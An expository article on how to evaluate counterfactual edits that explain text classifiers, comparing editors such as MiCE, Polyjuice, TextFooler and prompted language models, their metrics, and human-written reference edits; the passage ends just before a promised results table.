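# Evaluating counterfactual explanations of text classifiers when no correct edit is known

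## What a counterfactual edit is and why no single one is correct

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news article. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and people can't tell from the parameters why a particular review was labeled positive. A counterfactual explanation addresses this without examining the parameters. Someone edits the text slightly until the classifier's label changes, and the edit indicates what the label depended on. If "This movie was fantastic!" is labeled positive and "This movie was awful!" is labeled negative, the label depended on the adjective.

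The altered text is a *counterfactual edit*, and a method that produces such texts automatically is an *editor*. Researchers first developed the idea for tables of data, where a refused loan applicant might ask for the smallest change that would have secured the loan. Editors are hard to evaluate because a text has no single correct edit. In *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023) call this lack of ground truth an "insuperable barrier" to evaluation, but propose a way around it.

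### Three requirements

Filandrianos and colleagues set out what an editor should achieve. Let g be the classifier. It turns a text x into a list of scores between 0 and 1, one for each label, and the predicted label is the one with the highest score, written argmax g(x). Let f be the editor, which turns x into a new text f(x). Then:

1. The label changes: argmax g(f(x)) ≠ argmax g(x). An edit that achieves this is *valid*.
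2. The edit is minimal: of all the texts that satisfy requirement 1, f(x) lies at the smallest distance d from x. Usually d is the *edit distance*, the number of words one has to insert, delete or substitute.
3. The new text is fluent and typical of its kind, so that an edited film review still reads like a film review.

Requirement 1 allows the edit to produce any new label. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) require it to produce a particular label chosen in advance, the contrast label. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two labels, but with more than two, the explanation depends on which contrast label is chosen. Their example is the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", to which the answer is "the drawer". An edit that explains why the answer is not "on the bed" has to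 change whether the pillow case is in use, while one that explains why it is not "in the laundry hamper" has to change "clean" to "dirty".

The third requirement, fluency, is looser than the other two. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as a constrained optimisation (minimise the distance, subject to the classifier giving the desired label). The formula leaves out fluency, which the survey lists afterwards as a further property. The same list includes diversity, meaning that an editor should offer several different edits of the same text, so the survey's criteria already imply that there is no single correct edit.

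### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Suppose a classifier adds up word weights and gives the label "positive" whenever the sum is above zero. "Dull" has weight −1, "superb" has weight +2, and the other words of the review below have weight 0. The review "The plot was dull but the acting was superb" then scores −1 + 2 = 1, which is positive. Here are four ways to flip it:

| Edit | New sum | New label |
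|---|---|---|
| delete "superb" | −1 | negative |
| replace "superb" with "fine" (+0.5) | −0.5 | negative |
| replace "superb" with "wooden" (−1) | −2 | negative |
| replace "dull" with "dreadful" (−3) | −1 | negative |

Each of these edits has an edit distance of 1, the smallest possible. Requiring fluency rules out the deletion, which leaves the sentence incomplete. The other three edits do not all support the same explanation of the label. Replacing "superb" suggests that the label depended on the praise for the acting, while replacing "dull" suggests that the complaint about the plot was too mild to outweigh that praise. Both explanations are true of this classifier, and edit distance gives no basis for choosing between them.

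The table lists only some of the edits that flip the label. Replacing "superb" with any word that has a weight of 1 or less will also flip it, and that includes every neutral adjective.

### How four kinds of editor work

**MiCE**, the method of Ross and colleagues, uses the classifier throughout. It takes T5, a pretrained language model that can fill gaps in a text, and trains it further on texts from the classifier's domain. For each training text, MiCE computes gradients, which measure how strongly the classifier's score for a label responds to a tiny change in each word's internal representation. It masks the words with the largest gradients (between 20 and 55 percent of the text), puts the label in front of the text, and trains T5 to restore the missing words. T5 thereby learns which words go with which label. Filandrianos and colleagues say the classifier's attention guides the masking,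 but Ross and colleagues document using gradients.

To edit a new text, MiCE masks the words that matter most to the classifier, puts the contrast label in front, and has T5 generate 15 candidate fillings. It uses binary search over mask sizes from 0 to 55 percent of the text, searching for the smallest mask that still yields a flip. If no candidate flips the label, the three that come closest go into another round, for up to three rounds in total. On the toy review, MiCE would mask "superb" first because it has the largest weight, and T5 might fill the gap with "wooden". Because of this masking order, MiCE would probably never reach the "dreadful" edit, though that edit is just as small.

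**Polyjuice** generates edits without using the classifier. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built it by further training GPT-2, a language model that continues text, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Eight control codes specify the type of change, such as negation, insertion or deletion, and a user can also mark where the change should happen. A filter discards outputs that GPT-2 finds much less probable than the original. A user then selects from the remaining variations for a given use. To explain a classifier, one runs the variations through it and keeps those that change its prediction. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods, treats this last selection as the only step that makes Polyjuice an explanation of a particular model. For the toy review, the negation code might produce "the acting was not superb". If "not" has no weight, the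 sum stays at 1 and the label stays positive.

*TIGTEC* (2023), which presents a rival editor, objects that Polyjuice must learn from example pairs, which do not exist for every classification task. The objection seems overstated for ordinary sentiment classification, where general-purpose pairs cover much of what matters. It is stronger in specialised domains, and Wu and colleagues concede that Polyjuice can miss changes that depend on context or domain knowledge.

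**TextFooler** comes from research on attacks. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wanted texts that fool a classifier while people still read them as before. The procedure needs only the classifier's outputs:

- Delete each word in turn and record how far the score for the current label falls. Rank the words by that fall, leaving out function words such as "the".
- For the top word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms from a table of word vectors. Keep those with the same part of speech that also leave the whole sentence close to its old meaning, as a separate sentence-encoding model measures it.
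- If any of the remaining candidates flips the label, choose the one that best preserves the meaning and stop. Otherwise make the swap that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and go on to the next word.

On the toy review TextFooler would start at "superb", as MiCE does, but "wooden" could never be a candidate. "Fine" might be.

**Prompted large language models** are the newest kind of editor. The simplest version, FIZLE, uses a single prompt to instruct a model to change the text as little as possible so that it gets another label. CGG adds worked examples and a list of the words that matter most to the classifier to the prompt. Other methods prompt the model to first identify the words that carry the sentiment and then alter them. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) introduced iFlip, which replaces the single request with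 a loop. The language model writes an edit and the classifier labels it. If the label has not changed as required, the language model tries again with feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a ranking of influential words, or the language model's own written critique of its attempt. The loop stops at the first success because further rewriting can undo the label change.

How often an edit flips the label depends a good deal on whether the method consults the classifier. Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested three language models as editors, with BERT, a widely used network, as the classifier. Depending on the language model, FIZLE flipped 58.5 to 92.4 percent of film reviews from the IMDb collection, but only 16.4 to 41.6 percent of news articles from AG News, which has four topic labels. The versions of iFlip flipped 72.6 to 97.5 percent of the same articles. A single prompt yields a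 text that fits the new label by the language model's standards, which may differ from BERT's.

### Why there is no answer key

There is some evidence that real classifiers have ties, as the toy classifier did. Ross and colleagues ran MiCE on 76 IMDb reviews that people had also rewritten to reverse the sentiment. In every case, the human rewrite had flipped the classifier's prediction. People changed 14.9 percent of the words on average and MiCE changed 17.9 percent, but MiCE changed only about 30 percent of the original words that people had changed. Two quite different small edits can therefore flip the same classifier's prediction. The comparison doesn't measure ties cleanly, though, because people were trying to change the review's actual sentiment, while MiCE was trying to change the prediction.

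Even if one edit were strictly the smallest, nobody could be sure of having found it. An IMDb review runs to about 200 words. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are some 10 million ways to replace one word and about 50 trillion ways to replace two. MiCE typically changes around forty. Ross and colleagues report that it takes about 15 seconds to edit a review, and they acknowledge that their edits are not minimal in any precise sense. Nor can they guarantee the weaker property that no part of an edit would have flipped the label alone. The size of an edit also depends heavily on the search. When they skipped the training stage for T5 but kept the same classifier, MiCE still flipped 99.5 percent of the reviews, but it changed 36.0 percent of the words, compared with 17.3 percent for the full method. A large edit may therefore mean either that the text was hard to flip or that the editor searched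 badly.

The three requirements also conflict with each other. Wang, Qiu and colleagues note that staying closer to the original typically means flipping fewer labels. On AG News, with the largest of the three language models, FIZLE flipped the labels of 41.6 percent of articles at an average similarity to the original of 0.707 (measured by a sentence-encoding model, where 1 would mean identical in meaning). The version of iFlip that combined all its feedback flipped 97.5 percent at 0.460. Part of FIZLE's high similarity may come from rewrites too slight to flip any label, but there is still a trade-off between similarity and flips, and the definition gives no rule for how much of one to give up for the other.

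Fluency also conflicts with minimality. Filandrianos and colleagues point out that inserting random characters in the middle of a text might flip the label at a lower edit distance than any sensible rewording. Whether that edit is better depends on how strictly one enforces requirement 3. The choice of distance also matters. If distance is counted in words, "fine" and "wooden" are equally far from "superb". A distance based on meaning would presumably break the tie by putting "fine" closer, but for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

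The last obstacle, and the one most likely to mislead an evaluator who marks edits by eye, is that a change of meaning for people and a change of label for the classifier can each happen without the other. MiCE flipped the predicted label of one warmly positive IMDb review to negative by changing the rating at the end from 7/10 to 4/10 and leaving all the praise in place. A human reader would still find the edited review overwhelmingly positive, but the edit is a very informative explanation because it suggests that the classifier relied on the number. Ross and colleagues found that, in reviews with very small edits, MiCE removed and inserted ratings far more often than their frequency in the texts would predict. Wu and colleagues show the reverse case, in which "It is great for kids" becomes "It is great for no one" or "It is scary for kids" and the predicted label stays positive. An answer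 key made up of edits that people find sensible would exclude the rating edit and include these two, although only the rating edit flips the label.

### Explaining, attacking and making training data

Researchers use the same editors for three purposes, and the purposes disagree about what a good edit is.

An edit used as an explanation must reflect how the classifier behaves, even when the classifier is wrong. It may or may not change how people would label the text. An adversarial edit must leave people's label unchanged. If "love" becomes "hate" and the classifier's label flips, the classifier is right and the attack has failed, so TextFooler is designed to exclude such swaps. This makes its edit sizes hard to compare with those of other editors. Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy on IMDb from 90.9 to 13.6 percent by changing 6.1 percent of the words, about a third of what MiCE changes.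 The classifiers differ, so the comparison is rough, but an attack could easily look like the better explanation if edits were judged by edit distance alone.

Counterfactual edits used as training data need correct labels. They are usually meant to teach a classifier which differences matter by showing it pairs of similar texts with different true labels. People can write these pairs by hand, but *AutoCAD* (2022), which describes an automatic alternative, notes that this is expensive and that annotators' edits lack variety. Polyjuice reduces the cost of writing the texts, but people still have to label them because its edits don't aim at a particular label. When Wu and colleagues had crowdworkers label its output, between 40 and 63 percent of the new texts, depending on the task, had the same true label as the original.

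How good the 7/10 review is as an edit depends on its purpose. It is an excellent explanation. It is also a passable attack, because people still read the review as positive, although it changes a stated fact. It would be harmful as training data with the classifier's new label, because it would train the next classifier to rely on the number over the prose. Ross and colleagues warn against using MiCE's output this way.

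## Scoring label flips, edit size and fluency

An evaluator can measure how well an edit meets the three requirements without a reference edit, by checking whether the label changed, how much of the text changed, and how natural the new text is. These scores need only the original text, the edited text, the classifier and sometimes a second language model. Papers often use one name for several different formulas, and the choice of formula can change how the editors rank.

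### Label flips

Write x′ for the edited version of a text x, and ŷ(x) for the label the classifier predicts for x. Over N texts,

flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An evaluator who has chosen a target label t for each text replaces the condition with ŷ(x′) = t. Either way, an edit that barely flips the label earns as much as one that flips it by a wide margin.

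In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compare the classifier's prediction on the edited text with the original text's true label, because they want edits for training data. When this formula is used to score explanations, an editor that returns every text unchanged still earns a flip rate equal to the classifier's error rate. Their tests included SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Llama-3-8B had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of only 51 percent on SNLI, so an editor that changed nothing could score close to 50 percent.

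The change in target-label probability gives partial credit:

Δp = g_t(x′) − g_t(x)

where g_t is the classifier's score for label t. With two labels, an edit that raises the target from 0.05 to 0.45 gains 0.40 and fails, while one that raises it from 0.45 to 0.55 gains 0.10 and succeeds. An editor that never flips anything can therefore come out ahead of one that always does. Δp also rewards overshooting, since 0.99 beats 0.55 even if the extra confidence took ten more words.

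*MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas to pick examples for training language models as editors in seven languages. An edit gets one point for reaching the target, plus a graded score computed from the model's raw label scores z, before they are converted to probabilities. If the edit succeeds, the graded score is σ(z_t(x′) − z_y(x′)), where y is the old label and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. If it fails, the graded score is σ(z_y(x) − z_y(x′)), which depends on how far the old label's raw score has fallen. An unedited text gets σ(0) = 0.5, so the graded score is only meaningful alongside the point for reaching the target.

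### Edit size

Raw edit distance d(x, x′) treats a one-word change in a ten-word tweet and in a 200-word review as equal. Dividing by length corrects for that, but there are two lengths to choose from. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FITCF*, divide by the length of the original. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, divide by whichever of the two texts is longer. For a ten-word text the results differ like this:

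| Edit | Raw distance | Divided by original length | Divided by longer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete five words | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| insert five words | 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| replace everything with thirty new words | 30 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Dividing the number of word edits by the length of the longer text makes insertions count less than deletions and caps the score at 1, which hides excessive rewriting. One method in *FITCF* rewrote this heavily, averaging 2.10 word edits per word of the original article on AG News with the language model Qwen2.5-32B as editor.

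Embedding similarity compares meanings instead of words. A sentence-encoding model turns each text into a list of numbers e(x), and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity = e(x)·e(x′) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x′)‖)

Semantic similarity scores reward edits that preserve the meaning, which is awkward when the edit is supposed to reverse the sentiment. The scores also depend on the task. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten language models to edit film reviews and sentence pairs. Larger models flipped more labels on both tasks, but their edits scored higher on similarity only for the reviews, where swapping a few sentiment words is often enough. Changing how two sentences relate usually means changing who does what. Papers also use different encoders, so their similarity scores are not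 directly comparable.

### Fluency

Perplexity is the usual stand-in for fluency. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) t₁ … tₙ,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability a language model, usually GPT-2, gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50.

Predictable text has low perplexity, so an editor can lower the score by rewriting the whole input in blander words. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues report a perplexity of 309.53 for the unedited texts in SST2, a set of single-sentence film reviews. One version of their editor, with Llama-3-8B, scored 151.22, less than half that of the human-written originals. Polyjuice scored 258.32, and BAE, an attack that swaps words using BERT, scored 367.06.

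The perplexity ratio, PPL(x′)/PPL(x), takes the original text as the standard, so a score of 1 means that the edit is as predictable as the original. Dividing the average perplexities gives 0.49 for their editor, 0.83 for Polyjuice and 1.19 for BAE. Their editor has by far the lowest perplexity of the three, but its ratio is the furthest from 1. An awkward edit can also score 1 if the original review was just as awkward. Both measures rely on perplexity under GPT-2, which may not match readers' judgments of fluency.

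Perplexity also has no upper limit, so one garbled output can dominate a mean. In *FITCF*, two versions of the editor with Qwen2.5-72B flipped 96 and 95 percent of the SST2 labels with nearly identical edit sizes, but their perplexities were 595.71 and 207.55. A few outliers could explain that gap. McAleese and Keane (2024) report the median for this reason in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*.

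### Choices that change a ranking

An edit can count as a flip if it produces any new label, or only if it produces a chosen target label. In an example from Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 16 to a word problem about a box of sweets. They asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would become 25, but it answered 26 on the revised problem. This is a flip under the first rule and a failure under the second. Papers sometimes mix the two rules. iFlip, the editor that retries with feedback, stops only when it reaches its target, but Wang, Wang and Feldhus calculate its flip rate by the any-label formula. On AG News, which has four topics, a run that ends on the wrong new topic therefore still counts as a flip.

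**How many attempts.** Wang, Wang and Feldhus define flip@k as the share of texts with at least one flip in the first k attempts. It can only rise with k. If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance, five attempts would give 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. Their ablation, with the small language model OLMo2-7B as editor, shows how much of iFlip's success comes from retrying:

| Editor | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, first sentence edited | SNLI, second sentence edited |
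|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, one prompt | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
| iFlip, retries without feedback | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| iFlip, random words named as important | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| iFlip, classifier's confidence as feedback | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |

Retrying without feedback accounts for most of the improvement over a single prompt, though the comparison isn't exact because the prompts also differ. On the first sentences of SNLI, naming random words worked better than every real kind of feedback tested. To test whether feedback helps, an evaluator should give the editors with and without feedback the same number of attempts.

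An editor's scores depend on which valid candidate is kept. It might produce one valid edit that changes five words and has a target probability of 0.55, and another that changes nine words and reaches 0.97. Keeping the smallest valid edit improves the distance score, while keeping the most confident one improves Δp. Filtering the candidates also affects the scores. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) changes the opinion of one aspect of a product or service and preserves the rest. It computes its quality scores over the candidates that pass a filter, and its yield over all candidates. A stricter filter will usually raise the quality scores and lower the yield, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

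Choosing among versions of a method is another form of selection. Wang, Wang and Feldhus conclude that iFlip achieves the highest flip rate on every dataset, which is true of the best of its seven versions in each case. When Qwen3-32B edited the first sentence of each SNLI pair, five of the seven did worse than Causal What-Ifs, a rival method that flipped 48.2 percent of labels.

Averaging edit distance over only the successful edits can favor an editor that fails on hard cases. Suppose two editors work on the same four reviews. Editor A flips the label on all four, at edit distances of 2, 3, 12 and 15. Editor B flips only the first two, at distances of 2 and 3. A's average distance over successful edits is 8 and B's is 2.5, but on the two reviews that both editors flipped, they tie at 2.5. B's average is lower only because B failed on the two harder reviews.

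Including failed edits in the average favors B even more if B changed only one word in each, because its mean then drops to 1.75. The evaluator could instead assign every failure a fixed distance c. B's mean becomes (5 + 2c)/4, which exceeds A's 8 when c is above 13.5, so the winner depends on the evaluator's arbitrary choice of c. Comparing editors only on the texts they all flip is fairer, but adding editors leaves fewer such texts, and those that remain are mostly easy to flip.

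I would rather see the share of texts flipped within each distance. Editor A flips at least as large a share as editor B at every distance. Both have flipped half the reviews by distance 3, but B flips no more after that, while A reaches three quarters at distance 12 and all of them at 15.

This problem affects a table by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, who average edit distance over valid edits only. Where Mistral-Small produced no valid edits of arithmetic problems, the table lists a distance of 0, which looks like the best possible score because lower is better.

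### Who should judge the flip

To score whether an edit flips the label, we have to use the classifier that the edit is meant to explain. A classifier that labeled reviews as people do would not count MiCE's edit of a rating from 7/10 to 4/10 as a flip, although that edit explains the original classifier well.

When edits are used as training data, however, the true label has to change, and someone has to judge whether it did. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues studied which models can replace people as judges. Five language models edited texts from AG News, SST2 and SNLI using two prompting methods, and 15 judge models labeled the results. Ninety native English speakers labeled 45 sampled edits for each combination of editing model, method and dataset, with at least two people reading each edit.

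The most accurate classifiers did not agree most closely with people about whether an edit had changed the label. People judged that the label had changed in 80.0 percent of the AG News articles that Qwen2.5-7B edited with FIZLE. The figure was 66.7 percent when Phi-4, a general language model, classified the edited articles, 62.2 percent when Qwen2.5-7B did, and only 31.1 percent when BERT, fine-tuned on AG News, did. Yet BERT classifies ordinary AG News articles far better than Phi-4 (an F1 score of 95.1 against 80.5).

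They scored each type of judge by dividing how often it came closest to the human flip rate by how often it came furthest from it. The ratio was 2.17 for models unrelated to the editor and not fine-tuned on the dataset, 0.54 for unrelated models that were fine-tuned on it, and 0.83 for distilled models, which share the editor's architecture but learned from a stronger model's output. Even the best judges differed from the human flip rate by 22.78 percentage points on average.

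The human figures also have problems. Agreement between annotators was moderate (Cohen's κ of 0.55, where 1 is perfect), and people judged every sampled SNLI edit to be a flip, for all five models and both methods. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed them. In one of their examples, an edited baseball report has Randy Johnson striking out "14 deals" and his team ending a losing streak "in the stock market", which makes it hard to say whether the text is about sport or business.

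Their advice to use an independent judge without fine-tuning therefore applies to training data. It would be bad advice for explanations, which they explicitly say have a different aim.

The choice of classifier also affects comparisons between editors. In *FITCF*, the language model that writes the edit also classifies it to determine whether the label flipped. With FIZLE on AG News, Llama-3-8B had a flip rate of 93.5 percent and Qwen2.5-72B only 21.5 percent. Replacing one model with the other changes both the editor and the classifier, so Qwen2.5-72B may be a poor editor, or its predictions may be hard to flip.

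### When a model edits its own input

Using one model to both write and label the edits is the right design for testing whether a language model can explain itself. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested this by having a model label a text, rewrite it so that its own label would change to a given target, and then label the rewritten text. They ran the last step twice, once in a fresh context and once with the earlier conversation included.

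They used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets. Two datasets involve judgments about people. In DiscrimEval, the model decides whether someone should get, for example, a loan, and in FolkTexts, it judges whether someone earns more than $50,000. Two others, SST2 and a set of financial tweets, are for sentiment classification. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, and MGNLI contains sentence pairs like those in SNLI. For classification, they drew the target label at random from the other labels. For arithmetic, the target was the model's original answer plus a random number from 1 to 10.

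The table gives the percentage of edits that produced the target, first in a fresh context and then with the conversation included. These results use the plain prompt, with randomness switched off.

| Model | DiscrimEval | FolkTexts | Tweets | SST2 | GSM8K | MGNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 / 9 | 6 / 19 | 65 / 35 | 42 / 32 | 4 / 17 | 61 / 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90 / 77 | 67 / 99 | 88 / 71 | 94 / 86 | 13 / 61 | 87 / 69 |
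| Mistral-7B | 86 / 73 | 68 / 99 | 82 / 94 | 84 / 82 | 6 / 52 | 58 / 86 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 84 / 90 | 53 / 99 | 82 / 100 | 98 / 99 | 0 / 86 | 84 / 98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 37 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 86 / 97 | 98 / 100 | 2 / 21 | 91 / 91 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 84 / 67 | 100 / 100 | 75 / 92 | 99 / 99 | 6 / 85 | 23 / 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 84 / 66 | 34 / 50 | 77 / 96 | 92 / 54 | 3 / 54 | 72 / 95 |

Keeping the conversation in context raised validity in 25 of the 42 cells and lowered it in 13. The increase was largest in arithmetic, where Mistral-Small went from 0 to 86 percent. The likely reason is that the conversation contains the target, so the model can repeat it without solving the revised problem. That doesn't explain the 13 decreases, such as the DeepSeek model's fall from 92 to 54 percent on SST2. The fresh-context figure is the one to use, because an explanation should predict what the model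 will do when given only the new text.

Gemma-2-9B produced a usable edit for only 16 percent of the DiscrimEval texts, so its 37 percent validity there corresponds to about 6 percent of all inputs. Edit size varied a good deal even between models with similar validity. On DiscrimEval, Mistral-7B changed 32 percent of the text and reached 86 percent validity, while Mistral-Small changed 14 percent and reached 84 percent.

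A second prompt asked the model to name the parts of the text behind its answer and then alter only those. With this prompt, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 90 to 47 percent on DiscrimEval. Mistral-Small rose from 0 to 74 percent on GSM8K in a fresh context, but dropped from 86 to 1 percent when the conversation was kept in context. The paper does not explain this reversal.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to produce valid edits more often, but in their own table the larger model of the same family is ahead in 12 of 18 comparisons made in a fresh context. Kalyvas and colleagues also found higher flip rates in larger models, with a rise of 12 percentage points for each doubling in size across their ten models. They varied the context at a different stage, letting the model see its original prediction while writing the edit, and this gave the highest flip rate in 12 of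 20 settings. Their version of the name-the-evidence prompt produced smaller edits but fewer flips, so the edit-size score improved as the explanations became less reliable.

### The 2024 comparison and what came after

Early papers on editors often compared their method with attacks because they lacked other explainers to compare it with. McAleese and Keane tested five methods on 1,000 texts from the film-review set SST-2 and 1,000 from QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. They used BERT as the classifier for both.

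HotFlip is an attack that uses gradients to find the most damaging word swaps. CLOSS also uses gradients, but draws its candidate words from a language model so that they fit the sentence. Both could change at most 30 percent of the tokens. The comparison also included Polyjuice and two versions of FIZLE. FIZLE ran on GPT-4-Turbo, and its guided version first prompts the model to identify the important words. Similarity here is one minus the normalised edit distance.

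| Method | Flip rate, SST-2 / QNLI | Similarity, SST-2 / QNLI | Median perplexity, SST-2 / QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% / 88% | 0.86 / 0.92 | 653 / 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% / 99% | 0.75 / 0.95 | 489 / 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% / 39% | 0.53 / 0.69 | 139 / 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% / 42% | 0.70 / 0.77 | 277 / 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% / 26% | 0.72 / 0.85 | 312 / 80 |

CLOSS flips the most labels on both datasets, and the methods that write with a language model have the lowest perplexities. The similarity scores are harder to interpret because McAleese and Keane don't state whether failed edits count in the average. HotFlip, for example, has the best similarity score on SST-2 but fails on 37 percent of the texts. On QNLI, guided FIZLE stays closer to the original than naive FIZLE but flips fewer labels, as one would expect if it makes smaller edits. Polyjuice often returned only the question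 on QNLI, so McAleese and Keane had to add the answer sentence back with a hand-written rule.

They suggest from the QNLI results that an editor cannot always tell which words matter without the classifier's gradients, which now looks too pessimistic. iFlip, which uses only the classifier's label and confidence, reached a flip rate of 82.6 percent on the second sentences of SNLI, compared with 40.4 percent for FIZLE. The dataset and the editing model are different, so this result is suggestive but does not refute their claim. Averaged over all their settings, Wang, Wang and Feldhus report a 78.8 percent relative gain in flip rate over three rival prompting methods, with a 4.95 percent loss in similarity. Three participants also rated edits of ten news articles on a six-point scale, giving iFlip an average of 5.13 for overall satisfaction and FIZLE 2.93.

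The scores have barely changed. Wang, Wang and Feldhus use flip rate, embedding similarity and GPT-2 perplexity, and *MACRO* uses the same three but computes perplexity with a multilingual model. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), a study of models stored at reduced numerical precision, uses flip rate, perplexity and token-level edit distance. The CEval benchmark combines similar scores with human-written edits. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also reports flip rate and word-level distance, but warns that both only approximate an edit's quality.

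### Distance from the best edit

A small edit may still be much larger than the classifier needed to change its label. Measuring the excess requires knowing the nearest valid edit. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) could find it only because they used tiny inputs. Each input described a person or a house by two to four features, such as age and education, and each dataset contained every combination of values, fewer than 2,000 in all. They had the language model label every combination, then looked up x*, the closest one to the original input x with the other label. The excess distance of a proposed edit x′ is d(x, x′) − d(x, x*), on a scale where 1 is the full span of the dataset.

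OpenAI's o3 flipped its own prediction every time on all three datasets, but its mean excess distances were 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset in 46 percent of cases. Averaged over seven models, only 2.9 percent of edits were the nearest valid one.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest possible change, the share of exact matches rose to 14.9 percent, but most edits were too small to flip the label. On the income data, average validity fell from 97 to 36 percent. The valid edits by o3 now had excess distances of only 0.01 to 0.02. Part of that precision comes from the same selection effect as editor B's, since small edits succeed mainly on inputs that were already close to flipping.

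Nobody can label every possible film review in this way, and Kalyvas and colleagues state that when they call an edit close, they do not claim it is the smallest possible. Edit distance correctly ranks MiCE with its training stage above MiCE without it, but the scores would not change if both versions had missed a one-word flip in some reviews.

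## Using human-written edits as the reference

People can reverse the sentiment of a review by changing a few words, so their edits are the obvious substitute for the unknown correct edit. Two sets of these edits exist for the same 488 IMDb reviews, one written by crowd workers and one by researchers. Neither group was trying to explain a classifier, which limits how useful their edits are for evaluating explanations.

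### How people wrote the edits

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to revise reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The researchers left out the longest fifth of the reviews and drew 2,500 from the rest, half of them positive. Two workers revised each review. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2 percent, and kept one at random for each original. This left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

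For SNLI, the researchers started from 2,500 sentence pairs. Workers changed only the first sentence or only the second, and wrote one version for each of the two other labels. Three other workers then checked each new pair. After discarding about 9 percent of the data, the researchers had 6,664 revised pairs for training, 800 for validation and 1,600 for testing. Workers earned $0.65 per revision, and the whole project cost $10,778.14.

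The expert edits come from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a group of texts very similar to a test example, usually with a different correct label. Three annotators spent about 70 hours revising the 488 test reviews and 100 of the validation reviews, or roughly seven minutes per review, including checking. They aimed for minimal changes that kept the review coherent and factually consistent. In one review, they changed "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and replaced "sick" with "happy" in "felt quite sick by the end".

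Gardner and colleagues did not use classifiers when collecting the edits, because annotators who see a model's outputs start writing edits to suit its quirks. They wanted the edits to show where the correct label changes, so that they could test whether a classifier's label changes in the same place.

One way to evaluate a machine editor is to compare its text with the human text. Ross and colleagues did this and found that MiCE changed about 30 percent of the words that people had changed. Another is to score both sets of edits with the same metrics and see how close the machine comes to the human scores. A third is to check whether the machine changed the words that people regard as evidence for the label. Annotators can mark these words directly, or the evaluator can infer them from the human edits. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) takes the second approach, using the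 differences between the original and revised IMDb reviews as stand-in labels for the sentiment of individual words.

### Giving people and machines the same scores

In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison between the scores of human and automatic edits. Their editor works like MiCE, but a separately trained model chooses the words to mask. They judged every edit with an outside classifier, RoBERTa, which gave the intended label to 93.4 percent of crowdworkers' IMDb revisions. When CREST masked half the text, it reached 93.2 percent, but its normalized edit distance was 0.66, compared with 0.14 for the crowdworkers. When it masked 30 percent, its distance fell to 0.33 and its success rate to 75.8 percent. In a small study, raters found the crowdworkers' edits more valid and more natural than those of CREST or MiCE, although CREST's edits scored better on GPT-2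 perplexity.

Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024), in *CEval*, built a benchmark around both sets of human edits. They used the 488 test reviews and a BERT classifier that labels 89 percent of IMDb reviews correctly. They tested four editors:

- MiCE, which checks its edits against this classifier.
- GBDA, an attack that follows the classifier's gradients but also penalizes unnatural text.
- CREST, which checks its edits against a different classifier.
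- Llama-2, a general language model prompted with one worked example.

Llama-2 and the human editors worked only from the text. In the table below, distances are in tokens and cover only the edits that flipped the label. Text quality is the average of GPT-3.5's ratings for grammar, cohesiveness and fluency, on a scale from 1 to 5.

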